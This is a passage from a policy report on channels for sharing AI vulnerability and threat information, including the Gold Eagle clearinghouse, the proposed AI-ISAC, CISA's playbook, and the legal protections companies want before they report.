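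Gold Eagle already accepts anonymous reports without a blockchain. Anyone can report a vulnerability through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's web platform. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that people can leave out their contact details unless they want to join the discussions with software vendors and researchers. An anonymous reporter therefore can't help fix the problem, and nobody can ask them questions or hold them responsible for a false report. These limits matter less for reports of software flaws than for reports of misuse, because an engineer can test whether a flaw exists.

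Gold Eagle doesn't cover most of what AI developers would want to share anonymously. A jailbreak might count as a software vulnerability, but the developer may have no patch to distribute, because fixing a jailbreak usually means retraining the model or adjusting the safeguards around it. Gold Eagle doesn't handle reports of active attacks either, and companies should keep sending those through existing channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), also from Wiley.

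Companies may hesitate to share even suitable reports. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 Act should reduce this danger, but a senior White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress didn't renew the Act. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had exaggerated what Gold Eagle could do, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

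### The planned AI-ISAC

The proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would suit threat reports better. The White House's AI Action Plan asked the Department of Homeland Security, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set it up. It would be the first ISAC to cover a technology rather than an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably let AI companies exchange reports about threats such as autonomous malware and weaknesses in models, and brief the government on their findings.

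In February 2026 officials were still circulating a draft memo on how to create the centre, and CISA's Nick Andersen said they were considering several options. He wanted to get the design right so that the industry wouldn't feel a need to build a "separate, parallel group". There is no public sign that the centre has opened since. CISA does have a playbook, published in January 2025, for companies that want to share information voluntarily about AI vulnerabilities and incidents (CISA, 2025). It describes the legal protections for sharing and what the agency does with the information it receives.

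New sharing bodies don't always get the legal protection that companies want. The Department of Homeland Security recently created ANCHOR-CI, a council where operators of critical infrastructure can discuss threats with officials. It replaced an older council that protected participants from some legal liability. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the new council's founding document leaves those protections out. If the 2015 Act is still in force when an AI-ISAC opens, the AI-ISAC could rely on it for reports about cyberattacks, but protecting reports about scams and biological weapons would require a new law or a carefully written contract.
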